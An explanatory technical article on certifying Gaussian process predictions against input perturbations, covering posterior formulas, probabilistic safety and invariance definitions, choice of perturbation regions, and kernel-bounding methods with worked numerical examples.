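# Robustness guarantees for Gaussian process predictions under input perturbations, and calibrated uncertainty in safety-critical control

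## What a Gaussian process predicts and how its inputs are disturbed

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Statisticians and engineers use it to estimate an unknown function from a limited number of noisy measurements. The function might describe how a robot arm responds to a torque or how likely a message is to be spam. For each new input, a GP returns a prediction and a variance, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. The variance has made GPs popular in robotics, control and other work where a confident but wrong prediction can cause harm.

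The inputs are often slightly wrong. An attacker may alter them, a sensor may misread them, or a machine may carry out an instruction inaccurately. A robustness guarantee is a proved limit on how much the GP's output can change under any disturbance of a stated size. The guarantee applies to the model's estimate, not to the true function on which safety depends, so a prediction can be stable across a whole region and still be wrong throughout it.

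### From a prior to a prediction

*Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006) gives the standard definition in its second chapter, *Regression*. A Gaussian process (GP) is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. It is fully specified by a mean function, which most users set to zero, and a kernel k(x, x'). The kernel gives the covariance between the function's values at x and x', and so determines how much a measurement at one input reveals about the function at another.

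The most common kernel is the squared exponential,

k(x, x') = s² exp(−(x − x')² / 2ℓ²).

The kernel's length-scale ℓ sets how far apart two inputs can be before their function values become nearly unrelated, and its amplitude s² is the variance of the function at any single input before any data are observed. The choice of kernel also determines how smooth the function is assumed to be. *Sequential Inference for Gaussian Processes* (Waxman, Llorente and Djurić, 2026) points out that functions drawn from a squared exponential GP are infinitely differentiable, which is often too strong an assumption for real data. The Matérn family of kernels allows rougher functions, including ones with no derivative anywhere.

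Suppose now that each measurement is y = f(x) + ε, where ε is independent Gaussian noise with variance σ². Conditioning the joint Gaussian on N such measurements gives the two formulas on which all later bounds rest:

posterior mean: μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

posterior variance: v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here K is the N × N matrix of kernel values between the training inputs, k(x) is the column of kernel values between x and each training input, y is the column of measured outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Replacing x with x' in the second argument of k(x, x) and in the last k(x) gives the posterior covariance between f(x) and f(x'), so the posterior is also a GP.

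The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. In an example from Waxman and colleagues, with noise-free samples at times 0, 1 and 2.5, the prediction for time 2 gives them weights of −0.104, 0.328 and 0.744, so the nearest sample counts most. The variance is the prior variance minus the part the data explain. It depends on where the measurements were taken, but not on the measured outputs y.

A single measurement illustrates both formulas. With s² = 1 and ℓ = 1, the kernel is exp(−(x − x')²/2). If the measurement at x = 0 returned the value 1, with noise variance 0.01, then the matrix K + σ²I is the number 1.01, and the formulas become μ(x) = exp(−x²/2)/1.01 and v(x) = 1 − exp(−x²)/1.01.

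| Input x | Posterior mean | Posterior variance | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At x = 0 the mean is slightly below 1 because the model allows for measurement noise. By x = 3 the measurement has almost no influence, and the prediction is close to the prior. The mean of 0.01 there comes from the user's choice of a zero prior mean, so it is not evidence that the function is close to zero.

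If the measurement had been 5, the means at 0 and 1 would be 4.95 and 3.00, and the variances would be the same. With fixed hyperparameters, the outputs cannot raise the variance, no matter how surprising they are.

Robustness concerns how much f changes when its input changes, and the posterior covariance helps determine the distribution of that change. The covariance between f(0) and f(1) is 0.006, so the drop from x = 0 to x = 1, f(0) − f(1), is Gaussian with mean 0.39 and variance 0.63, which is a standard deviation of about 0.8.

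### Missing data and noise

The variance v(x) measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data. The noise variance σ² measures aleatoric uncertainty, which is scatter in the measurements. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two together, distinguishes them by describing aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain for someone who knew the true distribution of outcomes. The variance for predicting the next measurement, rather than the underlying function, is the sum v(x) + σ². In the example, this sum is 0.0199 at x = 0, with about half from each source, and 0.65 at x = 1, where nearly all of it comes from lack of data.

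Whether epistemic uncertainty can be reduced depends on which data one can collect. Textbooks often say that it is the kind more data will remove, which is too loose for safety work. Suppose an engineer repeats the measurement at x = 0 a hundred times. The variance there falls from 0.0099 to 0.0001, but at x = 1 it only falls from 0.636 to 0.632. One measurement at x = 1 would have cut it to below 0.01. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) makes the general argument with a more extreme example, in which no amount of data from the usual source helps to determine the unknown quantity, but a single sample from elsewhere reveals it. Similarly, a machine that has run for a year in a narrow operating range may have a huge log and still be almost untested just outside that range.

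The split between signal and noise also depends on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a richer model can turn what a simpler one treats as irreducible noise into learnable structure. In a GP, the hyperparameters (length-scale, amplitude and noise level) largely determine this split. The *Regression* chapter demonstrates this with data generated using length-scale 1 and noise standard deviation 0.1, fixing the length-scale at a wrong value and refitting the other settings. With a length-scale of 0.3, the fitted noise dropped to 0.00005 and the model treated nearly every wiggle as signal. With a length-scale of 3, the fitted noise rose to 0.89 and the model attributed most of the variation to noise.

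Users normally choose hyperparameters by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability density of the observed outputs after averaging over the unknown function. In that case it clearly favoured the settings that had generated the data, but it is less dependable in general. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, warn that the optimisation is non-convex, so the result can depend on where the search starts. In the one-measurement example, changing ℓ from 3 to 0.3 changes the posterior mean at x = 1 from 0.94 to 0.004 and the variance from 0.11 to 1.00. Any guarantee computed from the posterior assumes one choice of hyperparameters.

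### When the posterior is itself an approximation

The formulas above are exact because the noise is Gaussian. In classification the outputs are labels, and the GP describes a hidden function that a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, converts into a class probability. Multiplying the Gaussian prior by one sigmoid factor per label gives a posterior that is not Gaussian and has no closed form, so practitioners approximate it with a Gaussian. The Laplace approximation centers this Gaussian at the peak of the true posterior and matches the curvature there. Expectation propagation goes through the data points repeatedly, adjusting the Gaussian until its mean and variance at each point match those that the exact label factor would produce.

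Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008), in *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, compared these and several other methods and recommended expectation propagation in almost all cases, unless computing time is very short. In their two-point illustration, the divergence from the exact posterior (zero would be a perfect match) was 0.118 for expectation propagation, as good as the best possible Gaussian, and 0.557 for Laplace. A robustness certificate for a GP classifier normally describes the approximate posterior and does not account for the approximation error.

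Large datasets require approximation because solving with the N × N matrix takes time proportional to N³. For a robot-arm problem with 44,484 training examples, Rasmussen and Williams used an approximation of size 4,096. Sparse GPs summarise the data through M inducing points, with M much smaller than N, and let the data influence predictions only through the function's values at those points. Time then grows as NM². *Tighter sparse variational Gaussian processes* (Bui, Ashman and Turner, 2025) describes the variational version, which fits the summary by optimisation, as the de facto standard. It also derives a better approximation by allowing smaller variances at the training points. Two sparse GPs with the same data and kernel can therefore give different uncertainty estimates.

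### Where the disturbances come from

A disturbance from any source is modelled as a bounded region T around the undisturbed input x*, called the test point. T contains every input the disturbance could produce. For an image, T might contain all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a fixed amount. A guarantee has to cover all of T, but which property it guarantees is a separate choice. The property could be, for instance, an unchanged class label or a low probability that the function drops.

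An attacker is the most demanding source of disturbance. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make the model give a wrong answer. Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, point out that in computer vision the alteration can be too small for a person to notice, and that accuracy on ordinary test data does not measure vulnerability to such changes. Because the attacker looks for the worst point in T, good average behaviour over random disturbances gives little assurance.

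Measurement error is unintentional. A controller evaluates the model at the state its sensors report, which is near the machine's true state but not equal to it. Close to a well-measured point, a small sensor error distorts the model's stated confidence more than its prediction. Suppose that in the running example the sensor reports x = 0 and the true state is 0.3. The mean is 0.990 at the reported state and 0.947 at the true one, a small difference, but the variance rises from 0.0099 to 0.095, almost ten times as large.

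In the remaining case, the model receives the intended input but the physical system receives a different one. For example, a valve or motor may apply a slightly different setting from the one an optimiser recommends. *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2018) raises this problem for SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a system's parameters while keeping its performance above a safety threshold with high probability. This guarantee covers the parameters that SafeOpt selects, so it no longer applies if noise corrupts them before they reach the machine.

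Sensor and execution errors often follow a known distribution, so one could average over it instead of guarding against every point in T. Cardelli and colleagues observe that their region-wide notion of safety remains sound here. It is conservative, though, because a very unlikely point in T counts as much as a likely one.

Corrupted training outputs are a different problem, although "robust" is used for both, and a model can withstand either one and fail badly on the other. An outlier or a wrong label changes the posterior at every input correlated with that training point. If the single measurement should have been 1 and someone recorded 5, the mean at x = 1 is 3.00 instead of 0.60, even when the test input is exact. Outlier-robust GPs address this, usually by assuming noise with heavier tails than a Gaussian. An input disturbance leaves the posterior unchanged but changes the point at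 which the model, or the machine, evaluates the function.

For a controller that learns while it operates, the variance matters as much as the prediction. Models from physics are incomplete, and Scampicchio and colleagues give contact with the surroundings, imprecisely known masses and mechanical wear as examples of what they leave out. A GP can learn the remainder from data, but those data come from states the machine has already visited, and it must try others to improve. Suppose that failure means f(x) < 0. The posterior mean in the running example is positive at both x = 0 and x = 1, so a controller that used only the mean would accept both. Under the full posterior, the probability of failure is negligible at 0 and about 23% at 1. A chance constraint, which limits the probability of violating a requirement, would rule out x = 1 at any limit below that, and the controller could approach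 it in smaller steps and measure on the way. These probabilities still depend on the model's assumptions. With a length-scale of 3 instead of 1, the same single measurement gives a risk of 0.3% at x = 1, and a controller with a 5% limit would go straight there.

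## Choosing which robustness property to certify

Cardelli and colleagues show that a region can't be certified by checking that the GP gives each point in it a high enough probability of being safe. If the function's values at ten inputs are independent, and each has probability 0.85 of staying below a safety threshold, the probability that all ten stay below it is 0.85^10, or about 0.197. Each input would pass a test set at 80%, but the probability that at least one of them is unsafe is about 0.8.

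In a GP, the values at nearby inputs are usually correlated. If ten values were perfectly correlated, they would be safe or unsafe together, and the probability that all are safe would be 0.85. That probability is about 0.72 if every pair has correlation 0.9, and about 0.48 at correlation 0.5. Slepian's inequality gives the general rule that, with variances fixed, raising the correlations of a Gaussian vector never lowers the probability that all its coordinates stay below their thresholds. *Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs via Gaussian Sweeps and Faster Exponential Algorithms* (2026) gives a recent statement of the inequality. Correlation makes it possible to certify a region with infinitely many points. If the values were independent, the joint probability would fall to zero as points were added, but under a smooth kernel the value at a new point between two close neighbours is nearly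 the same as theirs and adds little risk.

Correlations can also be negative. In the earlier example of a single measurement of 1 at x = 0, with length-scale 1, suppose the input varies over T = [−0.3, 0.3]. The probability that the function lies more than 0.05 below its value at 0 is 49% at x = 0.3 and the same at x = −0.3. The probability of such a drop at at least one end is 92%, compared with 74% if the two drops were independent. It is higher because the measurement determines the function's height at 0 but not its slope, and a function that is higher to the right of 0 is usually lower to the left.

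Statisticians meet the same problem when they draw confidence bands around a curve. In *Calculating Probabilistic Excursion Sets and Related Quantities Using excursions*, Bolin and Lindgren (2016) note that pointwise bands have no joint interpretation, and they compute simultaneous bands that contain the whole function with a stated probability. Their software also finds the largest set on which, with a stated probability, a function exceeds a given level everywhere. An engineer can use this to fix the acceptable risk first and then find the region that meets it.

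### Formal definitions

A GP's prediction is a distribution, but a user often needs a single decision. *On the adversarial robustness of Gaussian processes* (Patanè, 2020) derives two notions of robustness from this distinction. In the definitions below, f is a function drawn from the posterior, D is the training data, δ is the largest acceptable change and α is the acceptable risk.

Cardelli and colleagues define probabilistic safety for one output at a time:

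P(∃x ∈ T : f(x*) − f(x) > δ | D) ≤ α.

The condition means that, given the data, the probability is at most α that the function lies more than δ below its value at x* for at least one x in T. If "there is" were outside the probability, the condition would only require the probability of a drop to be at most α at each x in T separately. The running example meets this weaker condition at α = 50%, although the probability of a drop somewhere in T is at least 92%.

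An attacker who knows only the model has to choose one disturbed input, and the probability that the function drops there is at most 49%. The 92% figure applies to an attacker who knows the true function and picks whichever end is lower, and also to a machine that will visit both ends.

Probabilistic safety counts only downward changes. That suits a classifier's score for the correct class, since a rise in that score does no harm. Probabilistic invariance counts changes in every direction:

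P(∃x ∈ T : ‖f(x) − f(x*)‖ > δ | D) ≤ α.

Invariance requires that the probability is at most α that the outputs at some x in T differ from those at x* by more than δ, measured by a norm ‖·‖ that combines the changes in all the outputs into one number. Cardelli and colleagues use the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, and their results extend to other norms such as L∞, which takes the largest absolute change. If ten outputs each change by 0.02, the change is 0.2 in L1 and 0.02 in L∞, so a value of δ means little without its norm. Invariance is the stronger requirement because it counts rises as well as falls. At x = 0.3 in the running example, the probability of a change above 0.05 in either direction is 87%.

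Both definitions measure change relative to x*. An absolute version may be more useful where a fixed physical limit exists. In *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) compute the probability that a network whose weights are sampled from a distribution maps every point of T into a set S of safe outputs.

For decisions, the definition depends on the cost of errors. The posterior mean minimises expected squared error, and the most probable class minimises the chance of a wrong label. Patanè and colleagues accordingly define one property for regression and one for classification:

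δ-robust posterior mean: ∀x ∈ T, |μ(x) − μ(x*)| ≤ δ

invariant class: ∀x ∈ T, class(x) = class(x*)

The first line states that, for every x in T, the posterior mean at x is within δ of the posterior mean at x*. The second states that, for every x in T, the model predicts the same class at x as at x*. The mean and the predicted class are fixed functions once training is over, so each statement is either true or false and neither involves a probability.

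The prediction range carries more information. It is the minimum and maximum over T of the posterior mean or, in classification, of a class probability. In the running example the mean ranges from 0.947 to 0.990, so it is δ-robust for δ = 0.05 but not for δ = 0.04. With two classes, the label is invariant if the range for one class lies above 0.5. With more classes, the label is invariant if the predicted class's lowest probability exceeds the highest probability of every other class. This test can fail even when the label never changes, because the extremes may occur at different points of T.

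Bounding the range of a model's predictions can also certify that the model stays uncertain. Wicker and colleagues proved that changing a nonsense traffic sign by up to 2/255 per pixel could not raise any class probability to 0.75. A system that acts only when a class probability is above 0.75 would therefore not act on any of those images.

In regression, a certificate of probabilistic safety with α below one half also guarantees that the posterior mean drops by no more than δ. The drop from x* to any one x is Gaussian, so its median equals its mean. If the posterior mean fell by more than δ at some x, more than half of the functions sampled from the posterior would also fall by more than δ there, and the certificate would be false. A robust mean does not guarantee probabilistic safety, however. In the running example, the mean is 0.05-robust, but the function itself has a 92% chance of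 dropping by more than 0.05.

### What the properties leave out

Patanè and colleagues acknowledge that their regression property ignores the variance. This matters most far from the data. Around x* = 5 in the running example, where the prediction has returned to the prior, the posterior mean changes by less than 0.00002 over the region from 4.7 to 5.3. Mean robustness is therefore nearly perfect where the model is most uncertain. Probabilistic safety would expose the problem, because the probability that a sampled function drops by more than 0.05 between x = 5 and x = 5.3 is 43%.

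A class label that stays the same can conceal the same loss of information. In the common probit model, which uses the normal distribution function Φ as its sigmoid, the class probability is Φ(μ/√(1 + v)), where μ and v are the mean and variance of the hidden function. With μ = 1, the probability falls from 84% when v = 0 to 69% when v = 3, but the label does not change. A range of class probabilities would show the difference.

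The probabilistic properties use the variance, but any error in the prior, such as a length-scale that is too long, also affects them. The probability of a drop of more than 0.3 at at least one end of T = [−0.3, 0.3] is 38% with the usual length-scale of 1, but 0.3% with a length-scale of 3.

None of these properties establishes that a prediction is correct, because each only compares the model's predictions at x and x*. A model that returns the same number with zero variance for every input is useless, but it satisfies all of them for any T and any δ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines adversarial examples in terms of the true label, so class invariance rules them out only if the model is correct at x*.

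Too much robustness can guarantee an error. Suppose the true function differs by 0.5 between two points in T, and the posterior mean stays within 0.05 of its value at x*. The mean then varies by at most 0.1, so it must be wrong by at least 0.2 somewhere. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a study by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, lists robustness separately from compliance with intended behaviour among the things that formal methods can assess. For a GP, showing compliance requires a bound on the gap between the model and the true function.

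### Worst-case and random disturbances

"Probabilistic robustness" has another meaning in the deep learning literature. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) defines it as the probability that a fixed model's prediction stays the same when a random disturbance alters the input. Cardelli and colleagues instead treat the function as random, and their guarantee covers every input in T.

The choice between worst-case and random robustness can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a user of the running example can tolerate a fall of 0.02 in the posterior mean. The mean falls further than that once the input is more than 0.202 from zero, so the model fails the worst-case test on T = [−0.3, 0.3]. If the input error is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, the fall exceeds 0.02 in only 4% of cases. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for the random version, argues that it is more practical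 because many applications only need the risk to stay below some threshold. Whether a 4% risk is acceptable depends on how often the system runs. If a controller takes 100 readings a second with independent errors, the fall would exceed the tolerance about four times a second. If the sensor has a constant offset, the fall could exceed the tolerance on every reading.

The gap between random and worst-case robustness widens with input dimension. Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, sought to explain why classifiers that fail under worst-case disturbances are fairly robust to random noise, and derived bounds that depend on the curvature of the decision boundary. In a linear model with d input dimensions, a disturbance of a given length changes the output most when it points along the gradient, and a random one typically produces only about 1/√d of that change. For a 784-pixel image,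 the size used in the MNIST set of handwritten digits, random noise typically changes the output about 1/28 as much as a worst-case disturbance of the same length.

When the input error is random and its distribution is known, a GP can average its predictions over that distribution. *Multi-class Gaussian Process Classification with Noisy Inputs* (2020) describes two ways: replacing the averaged prediction with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance, or sampling many possible inputs and averaging the predictions. With an input error of standard deviation 0.1 around x = 0, the running example's mean falls from 0.990 to 0.985, but its variance doubles from 0.0099 to 0.0197. This correction applies to the test input, but standard GPs also assume that the training inputs are exact. *Wasserstein-type Gaussian Process Regressions for Input Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) surveys methods for data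 that violate this assumption.

Even without an attacker, a worst-case guarantee is the natural choice when nobody knows the error distribution or a single failure would be intolerable.

### Choosing T, the norm and δ

For sensor error, the starting point is the instrument's documentation. *Type B Evaluation of Standard Uncertainty*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists manufacturers' specifications, calibration reports and earlier measurements as sources for estimating uncertainty. The engineer must find out what a stated "±0.1" means. If it is a hard limit, T can be the interval of half-width 0.1 around the reading. If it is one standard deviation of a Gaussian error, no finite interval contains every possible value. The usual compromise, given by NIST, is three standard deviations on each side, which contains 99.73% of values.

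When several sensors measure the state, the set of possible states is a box with a separate half-width for each sensor. With ten independent sensors and half-widths of three standard deviations, the true state lies in the box with probability 0.9973^10, or 97.3%. The safety case should include the remaining 2.7% risk. If the GP certificate allows a further 1% risk within the box, the total is at most 3.7%, provided that the model's assumptions hold.

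For an attack, the norm should match what the attacker can change. An L∞ limit allows a small change to every coordinate, while an L2 limit restricts the Euclidean length of the change. The choice has large effects in high dimensions. For example, altering each of 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a change of L2 length 2.8. A limit on the number of altered coordinates fits better than either norm for a spammer who can rewrite a few words completely but cannot touch the rest of the message. When T has an awkward shape, one can enclose it in a box. Wicker and colleagues point out that a proof for the box also covers T, but a failed proof for the box does not show that T is unsafe.

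According to *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), earlier work appears to have chosen disturbance sizes arbitrarily for each dataset. The paper proposes choosing the size at which attacks reduce a model's accuracy by a set fraction. This makes experiments comparably difficult, but it is a poor basis for a safety requirement because the size then depends on how vulnerable the model is rather than on the disturbances an attacker or sensor can produce.

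The system that uses the output should determine δ. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) gives a typical specification for a network that locates the centre of a path in a camera image: if no pixel changes by more than a set amount, no output may change by more than δ. In that case, δ would depend on how much sideways error the steering can tolerate. More generally, an engineer can find δ by subtracting the known losses from the available margin. Suppose a GP predicts 0.50 metres of clearance, the robot needs 0.20, and a separate bound limits the model's error to 0.10 throughout T. The mean may then fall by up to 0.20 before the robot is at risk. Without the error bound, no choice of δ would guarantee a safe true clearance.

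Computing a guarantee for only one size of T is rarely enough. Cardelli and colleagues altered selected patches of MNIST digits by up to 0.05 and then up to 0.15 per pixel, and calculated upper bounds on the probability of a drop in the correct class's score. With the larger changes, the bound almost doubled for some patches and hardly changed for others, and the patches' robustness ranking also changed. An engineer should fix the required size before seeing any results, then compute the guarantee for smaller and larger regions to learn how quickly it weakens as the region grows.

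### Comparing the properties

Certifying any of these quantities requires a sound bound rather than an approximation, meaning a bound that is never on the unsafe side of the true value. Every row of the table except the last concerns worst-case disturbances around a single test point.

| Property | Question it answers | What must be computed | When to use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilistic safety | How likely is the function to fall by more than δ somewhere in T? | An upper bound on that probability | Only a fall is dangerous, and uncertainty about the function matters |
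| Probabilistic invariance | How likely are the outputs to change by more than δ in any direction? | An upper bound on that probability, for a stated norm | Rises and falls both matter, or several outputs must stay stable together |
| δ-robust posterior mean | Does the mean stay within δ of its value at x*? | The lowest and highest posterior mean in T | The system acts on the mean alone, and a separate check covers its error |
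| Invariant class | Does the predicted label stay the same throughout T? | Bounds on the class probabilities in T | The system acts on the label alone |
| Prediction range | How low and how high can the mean or class probability go? | A lower bound on the minimum and an upper bound on the maximum | The system has its own threshold, or must recognise when it is unsure |
| Robustness to random input noise | How often does a typical disturbance change the answer? | An average over the distribution of inputs | The noise distribution is known, there is no attacker, and occasional failures are tolerable |

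## Bounding the posterior mean and variance over a region

Every worst-case certificate for a GP depends on the minimum or maximum of the posterior mean, the posterior variance or both over T. Evaluating these functions at many points of T may miss the extremes, which can lie between the points. In high dimensions even a coarse grid is infeasible, because two values per pixel for a 784-pixel image give 2^784 points. Gradient descent is also unreliable, because it may stop at a local minimum that is not the global one. The posterior mean can have many local minima, since it is a weighted sum of N kernel values, often with both positive and negative weights.

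Cardelli and colleagues avoid the search by replacing the posterior mean with a simpler expression that never exceeds it in T, and minimising that expression exactly. They generalised a technique that Jones, Schonlau and Welch devised in 1998 for the squared exponential kernel. Patanè and colleagues later proved that the resulting bounds converge. The method assumes that T is a box, with one interval for each input coordinate. For a region of another shape, one can cover it with several boxes, compute bounds over each, and keep the lowest and highest.

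### Writing the kernel in two steps

As a function of x, the kernel value k(x, xᵢ) is a bell-shaped hill centred on the training input xᵢ. It curves downward near the top and upward on the flanks, so a straight line that lies below it in one place may cross it in another. The curvature becomes easier to handle once the kernel is a composition of two functions:

k(x, x') = ψ(φ(x, x')).

The inner function φ reduces the two inputs to one number, and ψ turns that number into a covariance. For the squared exponential kernel with amplitude and length-scale 1, φ is the squared distance (x − x')² and ψ(φ) = exp(−φ/2). This kernel is hill-shaped when plotted against x, but as a function of squared distance it is a decaying exponential, which is convex (curved upward) everywhere.

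Patanè and colleagues require φ to be a sum of separate terms, one for each input coordinate, and ψ to be smooth with finitely many inflection points, where its curvature changes sign. They also need a function U that bounds any weighted sum of φ terms from above:

U(c) ≥ max over x in T of Σᵢ cᵢ φ(x, xᵢ).

For the squared exponential kernel, U can equal the maximum exactly. In one dimension,

Σᵢ cᵢ(x − xᵢ)² = (Σᵢ cᵢ)x² − 2(Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ)x + Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ²,

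which is a single parabola however many training points there are. Its maximum over an interval lies at one of the two ends or at the vertex. With d coordinates there are d separate parabolas, so a search through a d-dimensional box becomes d small calculations.

### Enclosing the kernel between two lines

As x moves through T, φ(x, xᵢ) stays within an interval. If ψ is convex on that interval, every tangent to ψ lies below it, and the chord joining its endpoints lies above it. The method uses the tangent at the midpoint, which keeps the error at the two ends roughly equal. If ψ is concave, the chord lies below ψ and the tangent lies above it.

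Suppose the interval contains an inflection point, with ψ concave to its left and convex to its right. The chord is then a valid lower line on the left part, and the tangent is one on the right part. A single lower line for the whole interval runs from the lower of these two lines at the far left end to the tangent at the far right end. This line never rises above the tangent, so it is valid on the right part. On the left part it is no higher than the chord at either end, so it is valid there too. With several inflection points, one repeats this step from left to right.

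Each training point now has an intercept and a slope for a lower line and for an upper line:

aᴸᵢ + bᴸᵢ φ(x, xᵢ) ≤ k(x, xᵢ) ≤ aᵁᵢ + bᵁᵢ φ(x, xᵢ) for every x in T.

The posterior mean is μ(x) = Σᵢ tᵢ k(x, xᵢ), where the weights t = (K + σ²I)⁻¹y are fixed after training. Multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. A lower bound on the mean therefore uses the lower line where tᵢ is positive and the upper line where tᵢ is negative. Writing aᵢ and bᵢ for the chosen line,

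μ(x) ≥ Σᵢ tᵢaᵢ + Σᵢ tᵢbᵢ φ(x, xᵢ).

Only the last sum depends on x. Its minimum is minus the maximum of the same sum with all signs reversed, so with cᵢ = tᵢbᵢ the lower bound on the mean is

μᴸ = Σᵢ tᵢaᵢ − U(−c).

Applying the same procedure to −μ gives an upper bound on μ. The procedure also works for approximate GP classifiers, because the Laplace approximation and expectation propagation change the weights, but the mean of the latent function is still a weighted sum of kernel values.

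### An example with two training points

Take the kernel exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance between two inputs, with training inputs at 0 and 0.6 and weights of 1 and −0.5. If the noise variance is 0.01, these weights correspond to measured outputs of about 0.59 and 0.33. Let T be the interval [0.2, 0.4].

The squared distance to either training input ranges from 0.04 to 0.16 over T, so both points share the same pair of lines. The tangent to exp(−φ/2) at the midpoint, φ = 0.10, and the chord between the end points are

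lower line: 0.99879 − 0.47561φ

upper line: 0.99923 − 0.47569φ.

The point at 0 has a positive weight and takes the lower line. The point at 0.6 has a negative weight and takes the upper one. This gives

μ(x) ≥ (0.99879 − 0.47561x²) − 0.5(0.99923 − 0.47569(x − 0.6)²)

= 0.58480 − 0.28541x − 0.23777x².

This parabola falls throughout T, so its minimum over T is at x = 0.4, where it equals 0.4326. The posterior mean at that point is exp(−0.08) − 0.5 exp(−0.02), or 0.4330. Since 0.4 belongs to T and the parabola is a lower bound, the minimum of the mean lies between 0.4326 and 0.4330. An engineer can therefore tell how tight the bound is without knowing the true minimum, which in this example is exactly the value at 0.4. For the maximum, the method gives an upper bound of 0.5189, and the true value is 0.5186.

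A cruder method, which bounds each kernel value separately, does slightly better in this case. Every kernel value in the example lies between 0.9231 and 0.9802, so the mean is at least 0.9231 − 0.5 × 0.9802 = 0.4330. This is the true minimum, because x = 0.4 is both the farthest point of T from the training point with positive weight and the nearest to the one with negative weight. Usually no single point minimizes every term. If the second weight were +0.5, the crude bound would be 1.385 and the line-based bound 1.4126, against a true minimum of 1.4132. The crude bound is looser here because it treats x as if it could be far from both training points at once, while the line-based bound accounts for x approaching one as it moves away from the other. Both bounds are sound, so a program can compute both and keep the higher.

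*An Efficient Spatial Branch-and-Bound Algorithm for Global Optimization* (2026) offers a similar choice. One version needs less computation and puts constant limits on each kernel term over a box. The other gives tighter, piecewise-linear bounds, with tangents below and chords above. The paper reports that both are much tighter than McCormick relaxation applied directly to x, a general-purpose method that bounds a formula one operation at a time. Extra lines can tighten the piecewise-linear bounds considerably. In the two-point example, adding the tangent at φ = 0.16 would close the remaining gap.

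Anyone who implements the method should rederive the lines, because one of the published formulas is wrong. Patanè and colleagues compute the tangent's intercept from the left end of the interval instead of the midpoint in their proof that the lines exist. In the example, this raises the lower bound to 0.433026, just above the true minimum of 0.433017, so the bound is no longer sound. A sign error can also invalidate the bound. Using U(c) instead of −U(−c) would give the parabola's maximum instead of its minimum, and so a "lower bound" of 0.518 for a mean that falls to 0.433.

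### Which kernels qualify

The decomposition covers most commonly used kernels. In the table, "scaled squared distance" means the sum of (xⱼ − x'ⱼ)²/ℓⱼ² over the coordinates, where ℓⱼ is the length-scale for coordinate j.

| Kernel | Inner function φ | Outer function ψ | Optimising a weighted sum of φ terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared exponential | Scaled squared distance | s² exp(−φ/2) | Exact, one parabola per coordinate |
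| Rational quadratic | Scaled squared distance | s² (1 + φ/2α)^(−α) | Exact, as above |
| Matérn, half-integer orders | Scaled squared distance | A polynomial in √φ times a decaying exponential of √φ | Exact, as above |
| Periodic | Weighted sum of sin²(pⱼ(xⱼ − x'ⱼ)) | s² exp(−φ/2) | A sound over-estimate |
| ReLU, one layer | A constant plus a multiple of the dot product x·x' | A formula involving the arccosine of φ | Exact, one end of each interval |
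| Spectral | Separate φ for each component | Exponentials and cosines | Rules for sums and products |

In the rational quadratic kernel, α is a shape parameter, not the acceptable risk. The ReLU kernel describes a fully connected ReLU network in the limit of infinitely wide layers. Cardelli and colleagues use the form in the table for inputs scaled to length one, and apply the construction once per layer for deeper networks. The weighted sum of φ terms is linear in x, so it reaches its maximum over a box with each coordinate at one end of its interval.

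For the periodic kernel, Patanè and colleagues maximise the contribution of each training point separately and add the results. The maxima may occur at different inputs, so the total can exceed the maximum of the sum. This bound can be tightened. Since sin²(u) = (1 − cos 2u)/2, the contributions along one coordinate are cosine waves of the same frequency plus constants, and they add up to a single wave plus a constant. The maximum of that sum over an interval is easy to find exactly.

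Sums of kernels need no new idea, because lower lines add to give a lower bound and upper lines add to give an upper one. Products need a further step. If k₁ is never below L₁ and k₂ is never below L₂ in T, then (k₁ − L₁)(k₂ − L₂) ≥ 0, and rearranging gives

k₁k₂ ≥ L₂k₁ + L₁k₂ − L₁L₂.

If U₁ is an upper limit on k₁, then (U₁ − k₁)(k₂ − L₂) ≥ 0 gives the matching upper bound,

k₁k₂ ≤ L₂k₁ + U₁k₂ − U₁L₂.

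Both right-hand sides are weighted sums of kernels, so the earlier method applies, including the rule about signs. These two rules extend the method to generalised spectral kernels, which are sums of products such as a squared exponential times a cosine. Patanè and colleagues include them because they can approximate any covariance function as closely as desired. The bound is looser for these kernels because each product adds error.

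### The largest variance in T

Write r for the column k(x), so that rᵢ = k(x, xᵢ), and S for (K + σ²I)⁻¹. With a constant prior variance s², the posterior variance becomes

v(x) = s² − rᵀSr.

The variance is largest where rᵀSr is smallest. Because S is positive definite, rᵀSr is a convex function of r with a single minimum. Minimizing it over the region is difficult because r cannot vary freely. Its N entries must all be kernel values for the same x, and they depend nonlinearly on x.

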